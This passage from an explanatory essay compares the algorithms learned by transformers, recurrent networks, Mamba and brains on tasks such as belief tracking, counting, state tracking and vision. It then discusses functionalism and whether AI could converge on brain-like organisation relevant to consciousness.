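Here n is how many steps ago the token z appeared, and c(z) is the change that z alone would make to the starting belief. For a 0, c(z) is about (0.27, −0.13, −0.13). The factor 1 − 3x appears because movement between states brings every probability closer to one third at each step. When x is 0.15, the latest token has a weight of 1, and the three before it have weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17.

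No correction depends on any other token, so attention can add them all in parallel. But the sum counts repeated evidence too heavily. With x at 0.15 and α at 0.6, a run of 0s gives these probabilities for state 1:

| Number of 0s | Exact belief | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

If the run continued, the exact probability would level off at 0.82 and the sum at 0.93. With α at 0.85, two 0s would take the sum above 1, so the sum is not always a probability.

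The trained networks closely matched this account. Attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and shrank at the predicted rate. The vectors that attention added for the three tokens pointed to the corners of a triangle. After attention, the network's activity formed the fractal that the sum predicts, which looks quite different from the fractal of exact beliefs. The feedforward part of the layer then stretched and compressed this pattern, separately at each position, into the fractal of exact beliefs. The match after attention was best when α was between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually worsened outside that range.

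Piotrowski and colleagues also tested a less obvious prediction, that the weights should alternate in sign when x is greater than one third, because 1 − 3x is then negative. With x at 0.45, for example, the weights would be 1, −0.35, 0.12 and −0.04. A single attention head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights are never negative. Transformers with one head predicted less well in these cases and formed an incomplete version of the belief geometry. Transformers with two heads did not have this problem. One head handled tokens an even number of steps back, and the other handled the rest with its vectors reversed, a division that the exact update would not require.

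### Where the architectures agree

Recurrent networks arrive at the same final geometry. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on Mess3 and two other processes. No finite-state hidden Markov model can generate either of the other two, but a short list of numbers can still describe an ideal predictor's beliefs. The researchers fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from each network's activity to these beliefs. For transformers and LSTMs, the angles between mapped activity vectors matched the angles between the true beliefs almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. Untrained networks fitted poorly, so the architecture alone does not explain the match.

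This is convergence between very different architectures, but the task accounts for much of it. As *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains, two contexts with nearby belief vectors must lead to similar predictions about the future. In Mess3, the predictions even determine the belief. With the settings used above, the probability that the next token is 0 is

0.26 + 0.22 × (probability of state 1)

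If a network predicts a 0 with probability 0.42, that prediction therefore implies a probability of about 0.73 for state 1, however the network computed it. Any two networks that predict Mess3 well must agree on the beliefs, at least implicitly. In the experiments, both architectures also represent these beliefs linearly, which the task does not strictly require.

The architecture affects how a network computes the beliefs. A one-layer transformer first forms a sum of separate corrections, which is not a step in the recursive update. Riechers and colleagues combined the activity of all layers in their main comparison, so that comparison could not have revealed such a difference. Someone who compared only the final representations would conclude that the two systems were alike, which is true of what they represent but not of how they compute it.

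Even the final representation may not be exactly the same. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 four-layer transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as in the original work on these representations. The error in the beliefs recovered by a linear map kept falling. When he trained one transformer for 100 million steps, the error eventually rose again and began to level off. He suggests that this network was approaching a representation close to the exact beliefs but achievable by a finite transformer. If so, a recurrent network might settle on a slightly different approximation, though the evidence comes from a single run.

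A model's behaviour alone is weak evidence of which algorithm it uses. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a transformer trained on hidden Markov sequences of 20 tokens. Within that length, the uncertainty of its predictions differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits. The difference grew smoothly to 0.0125 bits at 30 tokens and 0.0288 at 50. The paper interprets this as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. But a model that sums over past tokens, giving less weight to more distant ones, might also get worse gradually, because distant tokens contribute so little to the sum. Distinguishing between these algorithms requires looking at the model's intermediate activity.

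Finding a belief in that activity does not show that the network uses it either. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that the first study of Mess3 transformers recovered the beliefs without testing whether changing them would change the predictions. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) ran such tests on pretrained language models reading sequences from hidden Markov models. A linear map could recover the exact belief, and interventions on the corresponding activity steered the output. But a "soft n-gram" representation had the strongest causal effect (an n-gram is a short run of consecutive tokens). A model can therefore contain the exact belief while depending more on a simpler representation.

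Other small transformers show a similar gap between the exact belief and what attention produces. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examined 45 models whose attention followed a fixed pattern of positions. The exact belief in that task takes five values, but after attention the models distinguished only three: evidence for, evidence against, and evidence that cancels out.

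It is uncertain how far any of this applies to ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that a hidden Markov model generated the entire toy language in the earlier experiments, and that a network that can track beliefs there will not necessarily do so in real text.

### Counting with and without a counter

A counting task gives a clearer test of which algorithm a network uses, because researchers can write down the rival algorithms exactly. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) gave networks a sequence of 1 to 20 "demonstration" tokens followed by a trigger, after which the network had to produce the same number of response tokens and stop. The sequence contained no numerals, and the researchers left four quantities out of training to test generalisation. They analysed LSTMs,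 GRUs (another common type of recurrent network) and two-layer transformers, after training each to over 99 per cent accuracy.

They considered three algorithms:

- **Up, then down.** A single count rises with each demonstration token and falls with each response. The network stops at zero.
- **Two counts.** One count records the demonstrations and another records the responses. The network stops when they are equal.
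- **Adding up again.** Each demonstration token has a value of 1 and each response has a value of −1. At every step, the network adds up the values of all the tokens so far, without keeping a running total.

All three give the same answers, but they respond differently to interventions. If we replace a running count of 3 with a 5 from another sequence, a network that uses the count should produce two more responses than before. The researchers located each variable with distributed alignment search, then swapped its value between sequences. This table shows how often the network's remaining output was exactly what the algorithm predicted, for the version of the task with three kinds of demonstration token:

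| Network | Swapping a running count | Swapping the value of one token |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 95% | not applicable |
| LSTM | 99% | not applicable |
| Transformer without position information | 11% | 88% |
| Transformer with position information | 13% | 80% |

The recurrent networks fitted the two-count algorithm much less well, at 42 to 54 per cent. In another test, Grant and colleagues replaced a transformer's entire first-layer state at the latest position with one from a different sequence. If that state had contained a running count, the output should have followed the other sequence. For the transformers with position information, the swap did not affect the output in 96 per cent of cases.

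These transformers also relied partly on position. In the basic task, the trigger's position shows how many tokens came before it. When the researchers mixed in blank tokens that the network had to ignore, this shortcut no longer worked, and the success rate for swapping a token's value rose from 80 to 94 per cent.

This is some of the best evidence that an architecture can change the algorithm, because the networks compute the same function and the interventions clearly distinguish them. But the transformers had only two layers. Grant and colleagues proved that a transformer can update a running state only once per layer, so these transformers could not have counted to 20 that way. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an architecture rules out an algorithm, but not which algorithm a transformer with 50 layers would learn.

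The recurrent networks did not all learn the same solution either. In another version of the task, where the same token served as both demonstration and response, the success rate for swapping a single count stayed at 96 per cent in the LSTMs but fell to 37 per cent in the GRUs. The activity of one GRU moved along a line during the demonstrations, jumped back, then moved in the same direction again during the responses, rather than reversing as would be expected of a count going up and then down. Its speed during the responses depended on how many tokens it had to produce.

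With a more flexible linear mapping, however, the GRUs' success rate rose to 99 per cent. The same kind of mapping also matched them to the two-count algorithm, at 97 to 98 per cent, because the single count is the difference between the two counts. How similar the GRUs and LSTMs appear on this task therefore depends on which mapping researchers allow.

### Two algorithms in one architecture

A deeper transformer can use a wider range of algorithms. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied transformers that had to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. They looked for signs of four algorithms: one that updates the order one step at a time, one that computes it in a fixed number of layers, and two that use a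 tree.

The plain tree, called the associative algorithm, combines neighbouring stretches of the sequence as the tree for parity does, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements. The other tree algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. A tree then narrows down the rest.

To tell these apart, Li and colleagues ran a network on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. In a chosen layer, they copied activity from one run into the other up to a chosen position, then checked whether the answer changed. If the network uses a plain tree, the stretch they must copy to change the answer should grow exponentially with depth. They also trained linear probes to read the parity and the full order from each layer.

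Every model in the study closely fitted one of the two tree algorithms, and none showed signs of updating the order one step at a time. But copies of the same pretrained model sometimes learned different algorithms when only the order of the training examples varied. This is a problem for the idea that each architecture has one simplest solution that training will find. Models that learned the plain tree algorithm generally performed better on longer sequences.

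Design and earlier training both affected which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, with or without pretraining on text. Pythia models tended to learn the plain tree if they were pretrained and the parity method if they were not. Li and colleagues could also steer a model to the parity method by training it on parity first, or steer a new model to the plain tree every time by first training it to predict tokens in documents with a simple topic structure.

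In this case, the representations showed signs of which algorithm a model used. A linear probe could read parity from the early layers of models that used the parity method. In models that used the plain tree, the probe failed at every layer or succeeded only at the last. Comparing early layers might therefore have revealed the difference, but the final layers of both kinds of model contained the correct order. Li and colleagues caution that these signs are necessary but not sufficient evidence for each algorithm, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complicated.

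### What networks learn before they succeed

Partial success on a tracking task can show how a network combines information. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained transformers and recurrent networks on many such tasks. Beyond the first few steps, their transformers often identified a class of possible states but could not tell which state in it was correct. In one task, the states were the 12 rearrangements of four objects that take an even number of swaps, which divide into three classes of four. A transformer chose the right class 99.96 per cent of the time and the right state 24.98 per cent of the time, about what it would get by guessing among the four states in the class.

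The classes that a network can track depend on how it processes the sequence. A network that reads the inputs in order can follow just one of five objects. If the object is in place 3 and the next input swaps places 3 and 5, the object moves to place 5, so the network never needs to follow the other four. This does not work in a tree, where the network summarizes each half of the sequence separately and then combines the summaries. The first half might move an object from place 1 to place 3, while the second half moves whatever starts in place 1 to place 4. These two facts don't determine where the object ends up, because the second summary doesn't include what happens to an object in place 3. Parity works either way, because the parities of the two halves determine the parity of the whole.

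Zhang and Li proved a general version of this distinction, then checked which classes appeared in trained networks. In the standard transformers they surveyed, every class they found was one that a tree can combine. LSTMs and GRUs of similar size also passed through classes that work only one step at a time. On the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, six recurrent networks went through a stage in which they tracked the positions of two objects and had about a one in three chance of placing the other three correctly. All six later reached nearly perfect accuracy. No tree can use partial classes on this task, and the transformers did no better than chance after the first few steps.

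The recurrent networks used these classes to make their predictions. Zhang and Li found a small part of the hidden state that encoded the places of the two objects. This part had three dimensions in four networks and seven in the other two. When they copied it from one sequence into another, 90 to 99.9 per cent of the predictions over the next 50 steps followed the copied places. Copying the rest of the hidden state instead left most predictions unchanged.

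Zhang and Li describe the contrast as an observation, not a strict limit on transformers. One exception supports their explanation. When they made a transformer partly recurrent by feeding its representations from earlier positions back into it, one network did pass through a class that works only one step at a time. Mamba-2, a recurrent design with linear updates, often stopped at the same partial solutions as the transformers. As with the theoretical limits on these designs, the relevant difference seems to be which operations a network can perform at each step.

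Comparing the architectures is harder when one of them never learns the task. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a recurrent DeltaNet trained on 15,000 traces of running code learned to track five objects, and it generalised to longer traces with every random seed. A transformer of the same size did not learn the task. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) reports that a transformer fitted its training sequences for three objects but failed on new ones, while two recurrent designs kept track for 1,000 steps. The transformers that Li, Guo and Andreas analysed were trained on about 900,000 sequences. With limited data, transformers and recurrent networks may not learn the same function.

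### Shared features in transformers and Mamba

The results so far come from artificial tasks that reward exact tracking. The architectures may agree more on ordinary text. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared the transformer Pythia-160M with a 130-million-weight Mamba model. Both were trained on the same text, split into the same tokens.

Individual units in the two models had almost nothing in common. Wang and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each layer's dictionary had 24,576 features. For every feature in Pythia, they found the Mamba feature whose activity rose and fell with it most closely over a million tokens. They made the same comparison with a second Pythia model that started from different random weights, and with a second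 set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia:

| Compared with the original Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia with different starting weights | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia with new autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore reduced the match by only 0.02 more than changing the starting weights did. More than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a feature in Mamba. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to match one around layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

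The small gap may slightly understate the effect of architecture. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each feature had twice as many candidates to match, which tends to raise the best correlation. Wang and colleagues also compared the models in the other direction, from Mamba to Pythia, and maintained their conclusion. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those responding to a single punctuation mark, digit or word ending. Features for more complex themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. But complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so architecture is not the main reason for their weaker matches.

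Besides features, the study examined a circuit called induction, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" has appeared and "Ada" appears again, the model should predict "Lovelace". In a transformer, one attention head records at each position which token came before it. When "Ada" reappears, another head attends to the position after an earlier "Ada" and copies the token there, "Lovelace".

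Wang and colleagues studied Mamba, which has no attention heads, by replacing parts of its activity along chosen paths and measuring the effect on the prediction. The most important step was in layer 17, where an operation that mixes each token with its closest predecessors combined "Ada" and "Lovelace" and wrote the pair into the model's running state. At the second "Ada", the model retrieved "Lovelace" from that state. Both models therefore store a pair of neighbouring tokens and use the first to look up the second. Mamba stores the pair one position later than a transformer would, and Wang and colleagues do not know why.

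This is the strongest evidence here for a shared algorithm in different architectures, since it includes a circuit, interventions and models trained on real text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they judged how similar the circuits were by inspection rather than measuring it. Induction also suits both designs, because it needs one stored pair and one lookup instead of a long chain of updates. If Mamba-2's partial solutions are a guide, Mamba may be closer to a transformer than an LSTM is, so the result may not extend to every recurrent network.

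## From artificial networks to brains

Pythia and Mamba have different architectures, but both run on computers. A brain also differs from them in hardware. Its cells need energy and space, respond a little differently each time, and keep changing while the brain works.

### From compression to consciousness

Hammond extends the argument for convergence to brains, and then to consciousness. Several of his steps assume that brains and networks share a cost measure:

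| Step | Does it need a shared cost measure? |
|---|---|
| Learning is compression, and only a few ways of compressing data work well. | Yes, because what works well depends on what is costly |
| Networks with a common bias for simplicity learn similar representations, even from different data, because all the data come from one world. | Yes |
| Brains also learn most of their abilities. The genome has only 3 billion base pairs, compared with 100 trillion connections between an adult's neurons. | No |
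| Brains are extremely efficient, so networks in a similar enough environment should arrive at brain-like solutions. | Yes |
| Language models learn from text that people wrote, so in the limit they should model the brain processes that produced it. | Partly |
| AI agents face problems that consciousness helps people to solve, so they should develop something that does the same job. | Only if it has to work in the same way |

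The claim about efficiency is the weakest. A brain may be efficient because it uses little energy and space, while a network's training mainly reduces its errors, so both can be efficient without arriving at the same solution. Human text makes convergence more likely because it contains evidence of how people think, regardless of the hardware they think with. But different mechanisms could produce the same text, and a model would tend towards the ones that its architecture and training make easy.

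Hammond offers all this as a reason to take AI consciousness seriously, not as proof. He suggests that consciousness helps people learn from their mistakes and monitor their attention. He says that if a model also needs further training by reward to develop a sense of self, as he thinks it does, then most kinds of AI are not conscious.

### The functionalist case

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on a system's organisation rather than its material. Hilary Putnam, who helped to develop the view, took inspiration from the way different computers can run the same program (Shiller 2023, *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*). The main rival at the time was type identity theory, which identifies pain with a particular kind of activity in particular neural circuits. This theory has trouble with dogs, fish and octopuses. Their circuits are probably too different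 from ours to count, but few people would conclude that these animals cannot feel pain. Functionalists can say that different circuits do the same job. This is multiple realisability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind.

A thought experiment by Pylyshyn, later developed by Chalmers, makes the view more persuasive. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. You go on talking and acting as before. It would be strange if your experience faded while you continued to describe it in the usual words, so the organisation seems to be what matters.

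If this is right, different hardware is no obstacle in principle. But the surgeons copied the brain's organisation piece by piece, whereas Hammond needs ordinary training to produce a similar organisation without anyone copying it. Functionalism gives no reason to expect that training will do this.

Functionalists also disagree about what "organisation" means. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) distinguish functionalism about inputs and outputs, which they associate with Alan Turing, from functionalism about algorithms. If the right outputs are enough, an AI agent only has to share the brain's input-output function. If the algorithm also matters, a difference in cost measures could lead the agent to produce the right behaviour using the wrong algorithm.

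### What is costly for a brain

Connections between neurons take energy to build and use. According to Mallatt and Feinberg (2021), in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, natural selection therefore favours short wiring, and computer simulations show that the best arrangement groups neurons into modules with many connections inside each and few between them. Marr thought that biological wiring took few resources. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, replies that it takes more than Marr supposed, and that the layout of the visual cortex seems to result partly from keeping connections short.

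The units in an ordinary language model have no positions in space, so connecting any two takes the same resources. TopoLM, one of Hammond's examples, shows why this may matter. Its training objective included a brain-like constraint, a term that favoured a smooth spatial arrangement of units, and the model developed clusters like those in the brain's language areas.

Speed is another constraint. An animal has to react before a predator reaches it, so a slow method may be useless even if it gives the right answer. Cao notes that many mental states depend on the timing of responses, and that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A computer that could emulate a brain in theory might need far too much time or space to do so in practice.

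Brains also have to keep working while they learn. In Hammond's view, lasting changes to the connections between neurons take hours to days, so in the meantime people rely on working memory, much as a chatbot uses information from the current conversation without changing its weights. But the parallel is incomplete because, as Godfrey-Smith (2023) points out in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, neurons change through their normal activity and don't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice. Unlike a network with fixed weights, a brain therefore needs solutions that survive constant small changes in its parts.

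Energy and noise can affect which representation is best, even when the aim stays the same. Many neurons in the retina have a centre-surround response: light at the centre of a small region excites them and light around it inhibits them, or the reverse. Most neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond instead to edges at a particular angle. *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* (Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues, 2019) describes two earlier attempts to explain the difference, both of which took the aim to be preserving information about the image. Karklin and Simoncelli found that centre-surround responses are an efficient way to encode noisy images when neural activity must be limited, while edge detectors are efficient when there is no noise. Vincent and colleagues found that the retina's responses work better under a limit on the number of connections,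 and the cortex's under a limit on total activity.

### A narrow optic nerve

Lindsey and colleagues objected that nobody had explained why the retina and the cortex should be under different limits. They proposed a simpler cause: everything the eye sends to the brain must pass through the optic nerve, which has room for relatively few fibres.

They tested this by training networks to recognise objects in small greyscale photographs. The first two layers represented the retina, and the rest represented the parts of the brain that recognise objects. In most of the networks, they reduced the retina's output from 32 channels to 4, 2 or 1. A channel is a grid of units that all respond to the same pattern, each in a different part of the picture.

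With 32 channels, the retina's output layer mostly learned to detect edges. With four or fewer, it learned centre-surround responses, and edge detectors appeared in the next layer, as they do in mammals. When the researchers used two narrow layers in a row to represent the retina and the relay station between it and the cortex, both developed centre-surround responses. These responses also appeared when every unit could learn its own pattern, so the cause was the small number of units, not the small number of patterns.

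They also varied the depth of the part that represented the brain. When it was deep, the retina passed on the image almost unchanged. When it was shallow, the retina lost more of the image but did more to separate categories such as trucks and frogs. Changing the resources in one part of the system therefore changed what another part learned, even though the task and the photographs stayed the same.

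Real retinas may follow this pattern. The most common output cell in a mouse's retina seems to detect predators overhead, while the most common one in primates passes on the image almost linearly. But primates and cats also have strongly nonlinear cells, so Lindsey and colleagues say it is difficult to draw firm conclusions about differences between species.

These networks learned brain-like features just by recognising objects, without any data from neurons, as supporters of convergence can point out. But they learned them in the right places only after the researchers copied a constraint from anatomy. The comparison isn't perfect, because networks with wider nerves and deeper brains also recognised more of the photographs. And when Lindsey and colleagues added noise and a penalty on activity to a network with a wide nerve, it still detected edges, contrary to what Karklin and Simoncelli's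 result suggests. The effect of a physical constraint can therefore depend on the rest of the model.

### Locating sounds

Birds and mammals both locate a sound partly by the difference between its arrival times at the two ears, but some use different neural codes to do so. Barn owls have neurons whose preferred delays cover the whole range that the owl's head can produce, so the most active neurons indicate the direction. In small mammals such as gerbils, many neurons prefer delays outside the range the animal's head can produce. They form two groups, and the balance of activity between the groups indicates the direction.

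In *Optimal neural population coding of an auditory spatial cue*, Harper and McAlpine (2004) calculated which code would be most accurate. Two groups of neurons were better for small heads or low-frequency sounds, and an even spread was better for large heads or high-frequency sounds.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a head can produce delays of up to 0.1 milliseconds in either direction, and each neuron's response follows a cosine with one peak per cycle of the sound. A 5,000 Hz tone has a cycle of 0.2 milliseconds, so the possible delays cover a full cycle and neurons with different preferences respond very differently. A 500 Hz tone has a cycle of 2 milliseconds, so the same delays cover only a tenth of it. Across these delays, the response of a neuron that prefers zero delay varies by about 2 per cent of its maximum. The response of a neuron that prefers a delay of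 0.5 milliseconds, which the head cannot produce, varies by about 31 per cent, because the possible delays fall on the steep part of its curve.

The gerbil's and the owl's codes both maximise accuracy, and both use neurons. So even a shared criterion doesn't guarantee a shared solution when the bodies differ. However, the two animals receive different ranges of delays, so their brains do not compute exactly the same function.

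### Motion in flies and mice

The best biological evidence for convergence comes from motion vision. Borst and Helmstaedter (2015), in *Common circuit design in fly and mammalian motion vision*, compared the circuits of flies and mice, whose last common ancestor lived about 550 million years ago. Both animals detect motion in three stages:

1. They separate signals that a point has become brighter from signals that it has become darker.
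2. Within each pathway, they compare signals that have different time courses.
3. They merge the two pathways into four groups of neurons, for motion up, down, left and right.

Suppose a bright spot passes point A and reaches point B 20 milliseconds later. If the signal from A takes 20 milliseconds longer than the signal from B to reach a neuron, the two arrive together and the neuron responds strongly. If the spot moves from B to A instead, the signals arrive 40 milliseconds apart. The neuron can therefore distinguish the two directions.

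This is better evidence of a shared algorithm than a similarity score, because Borst and Helmstaedter compared intermediate steps and the connections between them. The similarity ends after the pathways merge. At this stage, a mouse's neurons each cover a small part of the scene and send their signals to higher brain regions, whereas the corresponding neurons in a fly each cover a large area and can already trigger a change of course through the wing muscles, according to the Max Planck Society's *Surprising similarity in fly and mouse motion vision*.

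Flies and mice may have inherited this circuit from their common ancestor rather than evolving it separately, in which case the similarity is much weaker evidence of convergence. Borst assumes that the circuit is the best way to compute motion with neurons, because it needs the fewest cells and the least energy. Even if he is right, it may not be the best way for a computer, which has different constraints. A computer can calculate speed by dividing the rate at which brightness changes over time by the rate at which it changes across the image, without comparing a delayed signal with an undelayed one.

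Eyes also suggest that evolution has only a few good options. Mallatt and Feinberg note that vertebrates and octopuses independently evolved very similar eyes, each with a single lens. Insects have compound eyes, which are less sharp but have a wider field of view and detect movement better. Mallatt and Feinberg agree with the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro that a mental state can have a handful of physical causes rather than hundreds or thousands. This is close to the contravariance principle, but two systems can still differ when there are a handful of solutions.

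### Different maps in human brains

Human brains also differ from one another. Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2026), in *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy*, used brain scans of 414 people to compare the map and the representation in each region of the brain. The map is where activity occurs within the region. They measured the representation by how much the patterns of activity for different tasks differ within the same person.

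In higher regions of the cortex, people had similar representations but quite different maps. Differences between maps correlated with differences between representations only in regions where the architecture is tightly constrained, such as those for sensation and movement. Petre and colleagues compare this to artificial networks that start with different random weights and still learn similar representations.

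They also studied 394 twins and found that representations were less heritable than maps and more sensitive to the environment in which people developed. This finding is less certain, because in an earlier version of the work, *Common representations underlie idiosyncratic neural topographies*, Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2025) found no effect of a shared early environment. Their heritability estimates were 4 per cent for maps and 1 per cent for representations, with overlapping margins of error.

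The results are good evidence that a representation can stay the same when its physical layout changes. But all the brains were human, with the same kinds of cells and general plan, and similar ways of learning. In the earlier version, the representations covered only 23 conditions, from tasks as different as gambling and moving parts of the body. Two people's brains could separate such tasks in a similar way and still differ in how they perform each one.

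### Predicting words

Comparisons of brains with artificial networks have found many similarities. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports that the layers of vision models correspond to successive stages of the visual cortex, and that language models correspond to some higher visual regions. Hammond relies mainly on evidence from language, citing a study in which Goldstein and colleagues recorded directly from the surface of the brain in people with epilepsy. They concluded that brains and language models share specific computational mechanisms, including predicting the next word before it arrives.

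Part of the evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words was that researchers could use a word's vector from a language model to predict brain activity recorded before the word began. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) applied the same analysis to two systems that cannot predict anything, a list of word vectors and the sound of the speech. Both showed the same supposed signs of prediction.

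The signs appeared because neighbouring words carry information about one another. "Happy" often comes before "birthday", so anything that registers "happy" contains a clue to "birthday", even if it predicts nothing. Schönmann and colleagues found that the usual corrections did not solve the problem. The brain may still predict words, but this method cannot show that it does.

Zou, Poeppel and Ding used a different method, in a study that appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026. As Zou, Poeppel and Ding (2025), in *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, describe it, they measured the magnetic fields of listeners' brains and compared the response to each morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning, with its surprisal. Surprisal is

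−log₂ (probability of the morpheme, given what came before)

A morpheme with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 has a surprisal of 5 bits.

The brain's response to surprisal was stronger within a chunk, such as a phrase, than across the boundary between two chunks. In "the old man crossed the road", for example, the response should be stronger at "man" than at "crossed". The size of the difference depended on how certain the boundary was. The effect also appeared in recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface while people listened to English stories. Zou and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts more precisely within chunks.

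The Ernst Strüngmann Institute (2026), where some of the research took place, explains this as a compromise between accurate prediction and limited working memory. A transformer has less need for this compromise because its attention can reach any earlier word in its input, regardless of phrase boundaries. If this explanation is right, brains and language models both predict upcoming language, but the brain's predictions reflect a memory limit that the model does not have. The response at a boundary could also be weaker for other reasons, such as the brain being busy putting together the phrase that just ended.

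### Can another material do the same job?

Rosa Cao, who developed the contravariance principle with Yamins, applies similar reasoning to functionalism. The more a part of the brain has to do, the fewer materials could replace it. Cao argues that neurons do much more than send electrical pulses, and that how the brain uses energy cannot be separated from how it processes information. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Nitric oxide, a gas, affects neurons by spreading through the tissue instead of following connections. Astrocytes, often regarded as supporting cells, directly control some behaviour in fruit flies. A chip that replaced a neuron would have to reproduce all the effects that matter, at the right speed. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that different materials could realise the same mental states, but Cao thinks it much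 less likely.

Shiller replies that the abilities of modern neural networks are strong evidence against any fundamental technical limit on circuits. But this evidence shows only that circuits can compute many of the same functions as people, while Cao is concerned with the organisation that produces these abilities. Cao limits her doubts to the mind as a whole, and is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities under restricted conditions. She also leaves open whether the same organisation would produce the same conscious experience.

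Godfrey-Smith objects to the idea of a perfect functional duplicate. He argues that functional similarity is a matter of degree, because two systems always differ in some finer detail. One process may take a millisecond longer, or two processes may be slightly less synchronised. If surgeons replaced neurons with chips, these small differences would accumulate, so we cannot assume that experience would stay the same.

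Chalmers answers that the brain is noisy, so its own results vary within a range, and a chip that stays within that range does as well as the brain reliably can. Godfrey-Smith replies that this works for a single operation, but the rules neurons follow change with use, and the effects build up over time. He may be right that the duplicate would gradually diverge from the original, but two copies of the same brain would presumably diverge too. The important question is whether the chips change in a way that affects experience, and he accepts that the point about degrees does not settle this.

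Godfrey-Smith thinks rhythmic electrical activity across large parts of the brain is important for experience. In an experiment he describes, researchers showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. A fast rhythm in the flies' brains synchronized with the small object's flicker after the researchers had stimulated a reward circuit to make that object more interesting. Similar rhythms accompany attention in people. He infers that animals with many different brain architectures can have experience, as long as their nervous systems have this kind of activity, which present-day computers lack. But the experiment connects the rhythm with attention, and the connection with experience is his conjecture.

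A computer might also have the right organisation but implement it in the wrong way. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, calls a system "enbrained" to the degree that dedicated pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its algorithm. A Bitcoin-mining chip is enbrained because each of its circuits always does the same part of one calculation. An ordinary processor reuses the same circuits for different parts of a program and for different programs. Brains are closer to the mining chip. The visual cortex, for example, keeps processing vision for years, although some other regions seem to have several roles.

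Shiller argues only that enbrainment might matter for whether a system has mental states. Engineers could build more enbrained computers, so the argument is not an objection to conscious machines in general. But it limits what someone could conclude from convergence, because a language model could run exactly the same algorithm as a brain and still lack enbrainment, and no comparison of their representations would reveal this.

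### Is a coarse match enough?

Functionalists can reply that the fine details do not have to match, because people differ in many details and nobody thinks a millisecond's delay would make someone unconscious. Cao discusses a version of this reply by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the brain to a tornado. The air in a tornado changes constantly while the spiral stays the same, and a description of the individual molecules would miss the spiral. The brain may also have stable patterns at a middle level, which other materials could reproduce. Cao agrees that descriptions of these patterns would be useful but doubts that such descriptions are likely to exist.

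The reply works well for some abilities. To decide whether a fly and a mouse detect motion in the same way, we can reasonably compare them at the level of the three stages above and ignore the chemistry of their neurons. Hammond also needs only a coarse match, because he expects AI to develop something that does the same job as consciousness and suggests this job may be fairly generic.

But a coarser description also makes a match less informative. Bechtel and Mundale, philosophers whom Cao cites, point out that people often describe minds in less detail than brains. If "pain" is broad enough to include both a human's and an octopus's, an equally broad description of their brains would also show much in common. Their brains differ in finer detail, but their pains probably do too. Similarly, a person and an AI agent might both monitor their own attention, but that alone would not tell us whether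 the agent has anything like the person's experience.

Comparing animals may suggest which coarse features matter for consciousness. Mallatt and Feinberg argue that consciousness evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods such as insects, and in octopuses and their relatives. All three groups have elaborate senses, large memories, and brains that contain maps of the body and the outside world. This looks like convergence on a shared organisation, but the shared maps are unsurprising because Mallatt and Feinberg used such maps, along with complex learning from reward and punishment, to decide which animals were conscious. All these animals have brains made of neurons, so the comparison leaves open whether the same organisation would be enough for consciousness in a computer.
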